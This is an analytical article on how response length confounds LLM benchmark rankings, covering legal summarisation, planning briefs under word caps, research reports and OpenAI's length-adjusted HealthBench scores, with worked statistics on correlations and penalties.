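The modest correlation between length and score mostly disappeared when Dou and colleagues analysed proprietary and open models separately. It was −0.11 among the proprietary models and 0.20 among the open ones, so length could account for about 1% and 4% of the variation in scores, respectively. They attribute the overall correlation largely to the weaker open models, which wrote less and scored lower, and conclude that length explains only a small part of the differences in performance once the type of model is taken into account.

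On a chart of score against length, the open models' summaries form a cluster at the lower left and the proprietary models' summaries form one at the upper right. A line fitted to the pooled data slopes upwards even if neither cluster has a slope, because it mainly connects their centres. In the extreme case, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, the trend within every group runs opposite to the trend in the pooled data. Here the trend reverses in one group and shrinks in the other.

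However, a leaderboard ranks averages, and the averages behave differently. The following Spearman correlations are calculated from the mean length and overall score that the paper gives for each model:

| Models | Number | Single summaries (Pearson) | Model averages (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Proprietary | 6 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Open | 6 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

(The shortcut formula in many textbooks gives −0.87 for the proprietary models, because it doesn't allow for the tie between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.)

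The open models rank in the same order by length and by score, except that two adjacent models are swapped. Among the proprietary models, the order is nearly reversed, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 wrote the most but had the two lowest scores. If length and score were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 2% of the time for the open models and 3% for the proprietary ones.

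The same figures show how much of the 0.76 comes from pooling the proprietary and open models. Every proprietary model had a higher average length and a higher score than every open model, so the proprietary models hold places 1 to 6 in both rankings and the open models hold places 7 to 12. The average place is 3.5 for the proprietary models and 9.5 for the open models, each three places from the midpoint of 6.5.

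To calculate a Spearman correlation, one multiplies each model's distance from the middle in one ranking by its distance in the other, adds the products and divides by the largest possible total. The difference between the groups contributes 12 × 3 × 3 = 108, the order within the proprietary group contributes −15.5, and the order within the open group contributes 16.5. The total is 109, and dividing it by the largest possible total, about 142.7, gives 0.76. The two within-group contributions nearly cancel, so almost all of the overall correlation comes from the difference between the groups.

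This supports the point that the overall figure is misleading, but it also qualifies the conclusion that length explains little. That conclusion holds for single summaries, where case difficulty adds a lot of variation unrelated to the model. Averaging over 100 cases removes most of that variation, and length then correlates closely with the models' ranking within each group, though in opposite directions. For the open models, average length alone predicts the ranking almost perfectly.

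The opposite directions are hard to explain by a judge that simply scores long answers higher, because that bias should have helped GPT-5 as much as any other model. They fit better with the idea that extra words help only until a summary covers what the expert included. But twelve models are too few to establish this pattern. Five of the six proprietary models also lie within 1.3 points of one another, so a different set of cases could easily reorder them.

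### Documents that did not fit

The gap between the groups may also be due to how much of each case the models received. Five of the six open models can take in about 128,000 tokens at once, and the sixth about 262,000. When a case was too large, the researchers cut text from the end of each document until the rest fitted. On the largest cases, most of the open models received only about a quarter of the record.

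On the smallest cases, where every model could process the full text, the proprietary models averaged 57.0 and the open ones 54.2, a gap of about 3 points. On the largest cases, the averages were 49.9 and 38.6, a gap of more than 11 points. A model can't report a ruling that was missing from its input, so missing input is a confounder that both lowers the score and leaves less to write about. It may account for much of the pooled correlation, and asking an open model for a longer summary would not restore the missing text.

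Some proprietary models also received truncated text, because the largest cases exceeded the input limits of the Claude models (200,000 tokens) and GPT-5 (400,000 tokens). Only the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 could read those cases whole, and all three still scored 4 to 11 points lower on them than on the smallest cases.

### Why GPT-5 was last on short cases and first on long ones

GPT-5's sixth place is an average of two very different results. The table gives overall scores by the size of the case in tokens.

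| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 51.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.4 | 53.8 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| Gemma3 27B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 44.9 | 38.3 | 32.3 |

GPT-5 ranked last of the twelve models on the smallest cases, behind even the two small Gemma models, but first on the two largest case sizes. Its score hardly changed as the cases got larger, while the other models' scores fell.

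Length could be a simple explanation. GPT-5 often wrote more than 900 words even about small cases, for which the experts wrote far less. For the two largest case sizes, the experts' summaries averaged about 1,200 words, while the other proprietary models typically wrote 500 to 800. GPT-5's summaries were therefore far too long for the small cases but closer to the experts' length than any other model's for the large ones. F1 penalises both omissions and content that doesn't match the expert's summary, so a summary of about the same length as the expert's has an advantage.

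Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 is better at working through a huge record. It scored highest on the 512K cases even though it had to work without part of the text. Both explanations fit the results, and only a test that changed the length of GPT-5's summaries while keeping the cases the same could separate them. Under either explanation, a law firm with small cases and one with very large cases would choose different models based on this benchmark, and the overall ranking doesn't show that difference.

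The experts wrote longer summaries, so it is also unclear whether the models left facts out because they could not find them or because they stopped writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was 11 points below its precision, and ten of the twelve models had a gap of at least 10 points. Dou and colleagues also tried a procedure in which a model works through the documents in pieces and fills in the checklist as it goes, without writing a summary. Recall was 28 points higher on average than for the top models' summaries, so current methods can find much of what the summaries omit.

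The procedure also collected much that the experts had left out. In a test on 40 long cases, Qwen3 30B-A3B filled in 188 of 1,040 checklist entries that the experts' summaries left empty and missed 15 that they contained. GPT-4.1, which read each case in one go, filled in 107 and missed 49. Although Qwen3 missed fewer entries, its average match with the human values was lower (0.35 compared with 0.40). Gathering facts is much easier than deciding which ones belong in a summary, and even the leading model struggled with that decision. For the median checklist item, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave less than the expert in 70% of the cases where the expert's summary covered it, and more in 59% of all cases.

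### How far to trust the scores

The residual score is the least stable part of GAVEL. GPT-5 scored 4.2 for residual facts on the smallest cases and 26.7 on the next size up, and Claude Opus 4.1 went from 3.9 to 20.0. There are only 20 cases at each size and a handful of residual facts in each case, so a few matches can change the average a lot. This makes the exact scores less reliable, but the finding that the two OpenAI models include more off-list facts is solid because it rests on a large difference in counts.

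The automatic judge makes mistakes as well. To measure them, the researchers paid for 160 hours of annotation by four undergraduates who had some familiarity with legal cases and were trained to use the checklist. When three of them annotated the same summary, their checklists agreed at 83.6 on GAVEL's scale. The first version of the paper reports that GPT-5 scored 68.2 against the annotators' version when it extracted the same information from human summaries. That score may overstate GPT-5's accuracy, because the annotators started from its extractions and corrected them.

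Such errors lower all the scores, but they would change the ranking only if they affected some summaries more than others. The extraction test used narrative summaries written by experts, so it didn't measure whether the judge is equally accurate on GPT-5's list-like ones. GPT-5 may have lost some points because of its format rather than its content.

The style score lowered GPT-5's result more directly. None of the five aspects measures length itself, but GPT-5 often wrote long lists instead of the requested narrative, and these looked little like the experts' paragraphs. Its style mark of 59.1 was about 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which accounts for 1.2 of the 3.4 points between them. Without style in the formula, GPT-5 rises from sixth to fourth, almost level with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The negative correlation between length and score among the proprietary models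 weakens but stays at −0.6 or stronger. Human raters didn't agree well on style either. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

The experts' summaries are an imperfect standard. In the detention case, the expert's summary stops on 1 July 2025, before the district judge had ruled on the recommendation to release the woman. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary adds that both sides objected and that the judge sent the matter back for new findings on 16 July. A reader would want to know this, but GAVEL can only count it as an extra because the expert's summary has nothing to match it. A longer, more current summary can therefore lose precision without containing any error.

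All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced most of them. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests newer models on legal research questions, found a similar pattern. Models that wrote longer answers tended to meet every requirement on a larger share of questions, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.7. Experts' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320, and only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the experts.

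*Legal Research Bench* attributes the correlation to underlying capability and notes that GPT-5.5 had the second-best result with one of the shortest answers, at about 990 words. One exception is weak evidence for this, since a correlation of 0.7 leaves room for several. The answers themselves are stronger evidence. Their extra length was mostly headings, background law and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points, while the experts went straight to the rule and the authorities for it. The extra material would seldom satisfy a requirement that the answer had otherwise missed. But the benchmark doesn't report the correlation separately for strong and weak models, and separating them changed the result in GAVEL.

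## Does the order of models change when all must write to the same length?

Holding length constant would help show whether GPT-5 led on the largest legal cases because of its ability or the length of its summaries. Testers can let models write freely and compare only answers of similar length, or they can state a length cap in the prompt and enforce it before grading.

### Comparing answers of similar length

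Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) introduced InstruSum in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*. It contains 100 pairs of a BBC news article and a specific request, such as the history of a gold mine in bullet points. They had GPT-4 compare other models' summaries with its own. GPT-4 preferred the summaries by Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, but these were much longer. On overall quality, always choosing the longer summary agreed with GPT-4's verdicts at 0.304 and with human verdicts at 0.112, where 1 is perfect agreement.

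Liu and colleagues then kept only the 20% of pairs whose summaries were closest in length, and Llama 2's lead disappeared. Its three sizes won 29 to 38% of the remaining comparisons and lost 50 to 52%. They conclude that no model clearly beat GPT-4 at matched length. A newer version of GPT-4 won 50% and lost 30%, but that is only ten wins and six losses, because each model had about 20 comparisons.

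Matching also changes the test, because each model is compared with GPT-4 on a different set of articles, those where the two happened to write similar amounts. If a usually wordy model writes briefly only when the request is simple, its matched pairs will mostly contain simple requests. AdapAlpaca avoids this problem by supplying a baseline answer in every length range.

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and counted how many arguments from a prepared list each answer made. With a 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 8.7 percentage points more of the list than Grok 4, but Claude wrote 881 words on average and Grok 280. In answers of similar length, up to 500 words, the standard deviation between models was less than 3 points, so the researchers attribute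 the gap mainly to length.

Their figures also show that the order depends on the length chosen.

| Words in the answer | Highest coverage | Lowest coverage | Claude's lead over Grok (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Kimi K3, 32.8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25.2% | 1.2 |
| 100–150 | Grok 4, 39.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32.4% | −1.9 |
| 150–200 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 42.1% | Gemma 4 31B, 34.3% | 3.1 |
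| 300–500 | GPT-4o, 49.5% | Qwen3.7-Plus, 41.5% | 6.5 |

Matching the lengths neither made the models equal nor produced one stable order. A different model leads in every row, and the best and worst are always 7 to 8 points apart. Some of the changes in leader are probably due to chance, especially in the last row, since Grok seldom wrote that much.

### Twenty models under a 3,000-word cap

MA-Bench, the military planning benchmark, sets the same word limit for every model. Its ten scenarios have 1,257 requirements in total, 157 of which describe mistakes that lose points. Models are told to write a brief with twelve sections and no more than 3,000 words, because anything beyond that is "discarded before grading". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models this way, with at least three briefs per scenario, and then ran all twenty again without the limit.

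The cap lowered the Spearman correlation between average length and score from 0.70 to 0.26, yet the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.95. Most of the order therefore survived a large change in length. Here are some of the results with the cap:

| Model | Rank | Score | Average words before the cut | Briefs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1 | 0.574 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 | 0.540 | 3,341 | 25 of 30 |
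| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 0.514 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 0.505 | 3,155 | 21 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 0.485 | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12 | 0.410 | 2,416 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 0.371 | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 0.370 | 2,111 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 0.302 | 1,663 | 0 of 30 |

Among twenty models, a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a typical move of almost two places, which can matter to a buyer. When the cap was removed, Claude Opus 5 rose from third to first and its score increased from 0.514 to 0.699. That gain of 0.185 is nearly twice the average of 0.098. Muse Spark 1.3 led under the cap but finished below Opus without it, so it must have gained less than 0.125.

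Removing the length cap narrowed the gap between two OpenAI models but did not change their order. GPT-6 Astra gained 0.078 when it wrote three times as much, and the older GPT-5.4 gained 0.123 when it wrote 2.8 times as much, so Astra's lead shrank from 0.115 to 0.069. GPT-5.4 without the cap (0.493) scored slightly higher than Astra with it (0.485). Comparing scores from tests with different length limits could therefore hide the difference between an old model and its successor.

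The additional text raised scores far less per word than the capped text did. Astra's capped briefs scored about 0.21 points per thousand words, while the additional text added about 0.016 per thousand. For GPT-5.4, the additional text added 0.032 per thousand. Both models also gained when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded them, by 0.107 and 0.133, so the gains don't depend on one judge. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) likewise found that two models scored higher on clinical tasks when the prompt asked for more detail.

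### How much of the link with length the cap removed

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite two models as evidence that length alone doesn't raise scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the longest briefs and scored 0.371, while Qwen3.8-Max never reached the cap and scored 0.410. But the judge saw only the first 3,000 words of Gemini's briefs, so the texts it graded were only about 600 words longer than Qwen's, although Gemini had written more than twice as much.

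The correlation of 0.26 has the same weakness, because it uses the lengths before the cut. Ten of the twenty models averaged more than 3,000 words. Counting each of these as exactly 3,000 raises the correlation between length and score to about 0.43. These ten include the top four models, and their average score was 0.452, compared with 0.398 for the rest. Neither correlation is precise with only twenty models, but the cap probably reduced the link between length and score by less than the published 0.26 suggests.

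When the reasoning setting went from low to high, Claude Sonnet 5's score changed the most, rising from 0.338 to 0.417, and its briefs grew from 1,584 to 2,321 words. The other four models' briefs grew by at most 11%, and none of their scores rose by more than 0.03. Some of Sonnet's improvement may therefore come from writing more rather than from reasoning better.

The ranks are uncertain. The 95% intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the ten scenarios, extend about 0.08 on either side of each score. Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Opus 5 are only 0.06 apart under the cap, so Opus may not really have been behind. Comparing two models scenario by scenario could give a clearer answer, because every model faces the same easy and hard cases. When the researchers compared Sonnet 5 at low and medium reasoning this way, the interval extended only about 0.025 on either side.

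Anthropic's content filter also lowered Claude Fable 5.1's rank considerably by stopping nine of its 50 briefs partway through. The model came eleventh with 0.428. Without those briefs it scored 0.510, which would place it between Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

### A similar test with research reports

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that search for material and write a report. A judge checks each report against a long list of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The score, in per cent, combines how many lines of research the report covers with how far it follows them. In one part of the study, seven models used the same search tools and the same copy of Wikipedia. The researchers ran these models again on 24 questions with a target length of 1,200 words.

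| Model | Words, no target | Score, no target | Words, with target | Score, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 49.1 | 1,198 | 43.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 45.2 | 1,496 | 44.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 45.1 | 1,350 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 43.2 | 1,225 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 36.9 | 1,239 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 35.8 | 1,163 | 33.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 32.1 | 1,035 | 34.0 |

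Without the length target, the ranking by length was almost the same as the ranking by score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. When the target brought the lengths closer together, the order by score changed only slightly. GLM 5.2 overtook Qwen3.8 Max and Gemma overtook Qwen3.7 Plus, so the score rankings with and without the target correlate at 0.93. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank by about a third, from 17.0 to 10.9 points.

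The two Qwen models give the cleanest comparison because they wrote nearly the same amount when given the target length. The gap between them fell from 13.3 points to 9.9, so length explained about a quarter of the original gap if the change in length alone caused the drop. GLM's win over Qwen3.8 Max is much less convincing because GLM exceeded the target by about 300 words and its reports were not shortened to fit. With only 24 questions, differences of one or two points may also be due to chance.

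Some tests have found complete reversals. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) examined problems on which large models had done worse than small ones. Requiring brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points and put them ahead in mathematics and science. These problems have right answers, and an unnecessary step can spoil an otherwise correct solution. Hakim chose them because the large models had failed on them, so those models might have improved somewhat on a second attempt even without the limit on length. The result gives little reason to expect reversals in summaries and planning briefs, where answers fail mostly because they leave things out.

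### A cap also tests whether models can follow it

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cut short 289 of the 660 capped briefs (44%), which removed about 18% of Opus 5's text. The judge never saw the removed text, which came from the end of each brief. In a brief that follows the order of the prompt, the last sections are the analysis of forces and the military objectives.

Opus's rise to first place therefore has two possible causes. Without the cap, the judge could read the end of its briefs, and the model could also write more. Grading the briefs Opus wrote under the cap, both in full and cut off, would separate these effects. None of the briefs by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 exceeded the cap, so their gains came from writing more.

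Following the length limit matters even more when the penalty for exceeding it is harsher. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) added word limits to 802 AlpacaEval prompts and gave an automatic loss to any answer that exceeded its limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and won only 29.2% of comparisons, while the open model Llama 3 70B exceeded it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. But among answers that kept to the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%. Llama's lead therefore seems to come from following the limit more often rather than from writing better answers, though the two models may have kept to the limit on different prompts.

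Models have trouble with length partly because they count their own words poorly. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models for answers of 16 to 8,192 words. It gives an exact match 100 and penalizes answers that are too short more than those that are too long, so an answer 10% over the target scores 82 and one 10% under scores 61. When the instruction required an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. When asked to report their own word counts, models tended to underestimate if they had exceeded a short limit and overestimate if they had fallen short of a long one. One small model repeated the number in the instruction.

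The same models did much better with "at most" limits, the kind MA-Bench uses, and 19 of them scored above 90 on average. But a model can satisfy such a limit by writing very little, so a high score doesn't show that it can plan a text to fill the space. Summaries were the hardest task for 19 models when the length had to be exact. *LIFEBench* also found that 21 models controlled length markedly worse when the source text was longer. This may help explain the overruns in MA-Bench, where a model reads up to 243,000 characters before writing.

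Newer models still vary widely in how closely they write to a set length. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, reports that this skill has not improved as fast as models' capacity to produce long text. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that all eight of their models averaged fewer words than allowed at every limit, from 50 to 1,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 98% of a 50-word limit, whereas Grok 4 used 28% of a 1,000-word limit.

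A generous cap can even make answers longer. Every model in that study wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much with a 1,000-word limit as with none, perhaps because the models treated the limit as a sign of how much the user wanted. In the planning test, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,090 words under the 3,000-word cap but fewer than 1,800 without it, and scored slightly higher with the cap. The same cap can therefore shorten some models' answers and lengthen others'.

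### Is choosing what to leave out part of the job?

Supporters of caps say that choosing what matters is part of a planner's job. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose 3,000 words because a staff brief is about that long, and they say the capped test measures prioritisation as well as knowledge. On this view, the uncapped ranking measures the wrong task, and Opus 5 belongs in third place unless it can put the most important material in the first 3,000 words.

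Stating a limit also leaves less to guesswork, because every model gets the same information about how long an answer the reader wants. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. If a benchmark doesn't specify a length, it partly rewards models whose default length happens to match what the graders want.

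The planning results suggest that models are only partly good at prioritizing. Under the cap, they met 56.9% of the critically important requirements, 37.5% of the important ones and 41.5% of the slightly important ones. If they had filled the space strictly in order of importance, they would have met the smallest share of the slightly important ones. The requirements also differ in difficulty, so these figures don't prove that the models misjudged what mattered. Still, a test without a cap would give them less reason to choose between requirements.

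One argument against length caps is that many readers want completeness. Huang and colleagues also argue that identical lengths add a test of compression and selection, "changing the evaluation target", so they keep their main ranking uncapped. But models select material even without a limit. In the same study, 47% of the facts fully covered in the retrieved material were not fully covered in the final reports. Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved material with slightly broader coverage than Qwen3.8 Max did (52.9% against 49.4%), but its reports covered much less (33.8% against 44.4%), so much of the difference between these two models arose in the writing.

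The more serious objection is that a word limit can penalise models for poor counting, which has little to do with military judgment and which ordinary software can fix. A model that writes in one attempt can't check the word count and cut a weak paragraph before submitting the brief, as a human planner can, and a tester who removes the end of its text may delete its best material. Zarei and colleagues avoided this problem by sending news summaries of the wrong length back for revision. With such a procedure, a ranking under a word limit would depend more on what each model kept.

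Any single limit is also partly arbitrary. MA-Bench has 110 positive requirements per scenario on average, so 3,000 words leave about 27 words for each. The scenario with the longest rubric leaves even fewer, and even an excellent writer might have to omit some requirements. Testing several limits would show where the order changes, as the results of Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan do for short answers. Briefs written by human planners would also help. Planners graded some of the models' work but wrote no briefs themselves, so nobody knows whether the leading score of 0.574 reflects poor prioritising or is close to what a good staff could fit into 3,000 words.

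## How does a penalty per character change medical rankings?

A length-adjusted score deducts a fixed amount for each unit of length above a set point. Unlike a word limit, it does not change what models write. OpenAI publishes such scores for medical answers, and other researchers have applied its formula to their own results. The penalty reverses some rankings and does not change others.

### HealthBench and its successor for clinicians

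OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company created the benchmark's 5,000 realistic medical scenarios with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The scenarios cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. GPT-4.1 grades the answers against rubrics that contain about 48,000 criteria.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. As in MA-Bench, an answer's score is its net points divided by the maximum it could have earned.

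HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. It has 525 conversations in which clinicians use a chatbot for their work, and physicians again wrote the rubrics. OpenAI found that progress on this version predicts progress on its other internal medical tests much better than progress on the original does.

### A price for every 500 characters

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, explains why the company began to adjust for length. Its concern is that developers could raise their scores by making answers longer without making them more useful or safer. The adjustment is:

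adjusted score = raw score − k × (characters − 2,000) / 500

Scores run from 0 to 100. The penalty per 500 characters, k, is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional and 2.99 for HealthBench. It is 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset, and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, where recent models all score around 95. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 55.6 on HealthBench with an average of 1,764 characters. This is 236 characters below the 2,000-character reference point, so the adjustment adds 2.99 × 236/500 = 1.4 points, for an adjusted score of 57.0. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with 4,222 characters, so the adjustment subtracts 13.3 points, for an adjusted score of 50.9.

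OpenAI estimated k by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how scores rose with length. This keeps differences in ability between models out of the estimate, but k, like the length coefficient in a regression, still combines credit for useful additions with any reward for padding. A model that gains exactly k points from every 500 extra characters has the same adjusted score at any length, while a model that gains more can still raise its adjusted score by writing more.

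### One ranking overturned, another unchanged

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the length, raw score and adjusted score of eight models.

| Model | HealthBench: characters | Raw | Adjusted | Professional: characters | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
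| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 3,618 | 62.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 3,389 | 59.8 | 55.7 |

The raw HealthBench ranking is almost a ranking by length, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between characters and score. With the penalty per character, that correlation drops to −0.08, and the new ranking is almost uncorrelated with the old one (0.06). GPT-5.1 falls from first to last, and GPT-5.6 Sol rises from seventh to a tie for second. On HealthBench Professional, the penalty does not change the order.

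The adjustment matters more on HealthBench than on Professional because the penalty is larger relative to the differences in score. Raw scores on HealthBench span 8.8 points, while the penalties for GPT-5.1 and Sol differ by 14.7. On Professional, raw scores span 16.1 points, and the penalties for the same two models differ by only 4.8. Sol also has the highest raw score and the shortest answers on Professional, so it would rank first there however large the penalty.

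Sol's raw HealthBench score is 7.5 points lower than that of GPT-5, its predecessor from 2025, but its score on HealthBench Professional is 13.1 points higher. It is more plausible that Sol's answers became too short for the old rubrics than that it lost medical knowledge, which is a good reason to adjust HealthBench scores in some way. But the adjusted ranking means little, because seven of the eight models score between 54.0 and 57.7. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for leading models and recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress.

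### The price can decide the winner

If HealthBench had the same penalty per character as HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.1 would rank fourth instead of last. Several comparisons between models depend on k, but the system cards give no margin of error for it.

In *MeditronFO*, medical training raised the HealthBench score of the open model Apertus-70B from 39.4 to 49.3, but it also lengthened the average answer from 3,250 characters to 5,061. The paper subtracted 1.47 points per 500 characters, which cut the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6. But OpenAI set that penalty for HealthBench Professional, and its penalty for HealthBench is 2.99 points. At that rate, the extra 1,810 characters would lose the model 10.8 points, more than it gained. On the Hard subset, where training also added 10.0 points, OpenAI's penalty of 3.92 would remove the gain too.

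It isn't clear which penalty per character is right for these answers, because a penalty estimated with one judge may not suit another. *MeditronFO* used Gemma 4 31B as its judge, and a judge that is more lenient than OpenAI's on partly met criteria might score longer answers higher or lower than OpenAI's would.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the South Korean internet company NAVER, gives HealthBench Professional scores in which the length penalty reverses the order of two leading models. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.94 to 62.36 on raw scores but trails by 57.76 to 59.08 after the penalty. At OpenAI's rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters, these deductions imply average lengths of about 5,460 characters for Claude and 3,120 for GPT. The two models would tie at a rate of 1.19 points, about a fifth lower. OpenAI estimated the rate from its own models only,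 so its figures don't show how much Claude gains from writing more.

A developer that sets the length penalty also has an interest in the resulting rankings. GPT-5.5 Instant trailed GPT-5.2 Instant on raw HealthBench scores, 50.9 to 51.5, but led 51.4 to 50.6 on the length-adjusted scores that OpenAI introduced in the same document. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the formula to produce this reversal. It also published the raw scores and response lengths, and GPT-5.5 Instant led on HealthBench Professional with or without the adjustment.

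### Why scores from different laboratories don't line up

Readers can't safely compare adjusted scores from different documents. The KMed team measured GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score on HealthBench Professional at 62.36, while OpenAI reports 64.1. That 1.7-point gap between two runs of the same model is larger than Sol's adjusted lead over Claude Opus 5. Raw HealthBench scores also vary with the judge. The version of HealthBench in Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge by default instead of GPT-4.1.

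OpenAI updated its version of HealthBench in May 2026 and recalculated older models' scores. In September, it revised GPT-6 Astra's scores because of a misconfiguration. When Astra launched, Vellum, a software vendor, listed length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 63.4 for Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Without raw scores and lengths, a reader can't tell whether Fable 5.1 gave worse answers than Fable 5 or only longer ones. About 1,460 extra characters would explain the whole 4.3-point difference.

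Some developers emphasize raw scores instead. The KMed team mainly claims that its model has the highest unadjusted HealthBench Hard score of all the models compared, including proprietary ones. The model scored 51.48 in its reasoning mode, compared with 23.80 for the model it started from. Under OpenAI's length penalty for HealthBench Hard, about 1,280 extra characters would cancel a ten-point lead.

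Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* provides no independent check on these rankings because it doesn't include HealthBench. The index combines six tests of medical knowledge, reasoning and office work, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 58 points.

### A Chinese benchmark with its own price

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* estimates a penalty per character for a different set of medical tasks. Its benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, is in Chinese and includes 852 standardised scenarios, which state the clinical question, and 365 real laboratory reports, in which the model has to recognise the problem itself. An answer's score is the share of the available points it earns, from 0 to 1. If it makes any error the rubric lists as critical to safety, such as altering a test result, it scores zero.

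To measure the effect of length, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to a third of these tasks. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and Qwen's from about 824 to 2,519. They then fitted a straight line to the average scores and lengths for each model on each type of task. The four slopes, in points per 1,000 characters on a scale of 0 to 1, were:

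| | Standardised scenarios | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 | 0.057 |

The average is 0.0575 per 1,000 characters. On a scale of 0 to 100, that is 2.9 points per 500 characters, nearly the same as OpenAI's penalty for HealthBench. The agreement may be a coincidence, because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

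The researchers set the reference point at the median length of all ten models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for the standardised scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports. They fixed the procedure before evaluating any model, so they couldn't choose a formula to suit the result.

| Model | Standardised: characters | Raw | Adjusted | Laboratory: characters | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
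| Baichuan-M4 | 1,173 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 1,467 | 0.374 | 0.386 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,181 | 0.453 | 0.407 | 2,503 | 0.252 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,655 | 0.448 | 0.426 | 2,059 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| Kimi-K3 | 933 | 0.442 | 0.456 | 1,448 | 0.345 | 0.358 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,291 | 0.378 | 0.376 | 2,301 | 0.226 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 749 | 0.374 | 0.398 | 1,217 | 0.313 | 0.341 |
| OpenEvidence | 1,488 | 0.363 | 0.352 | 2,178 | 0.447 | 0.424 |
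| GLM-5.3 | 880 | 0.322 | 0.338 | 1,431 | 0.328 | 0.344 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 676 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 1,816 | 0.253 | 0.248 |
| Spark X2 | 1,320 | 0.292 | 0.288 | 1,586 | 0.182 | 0.189 |

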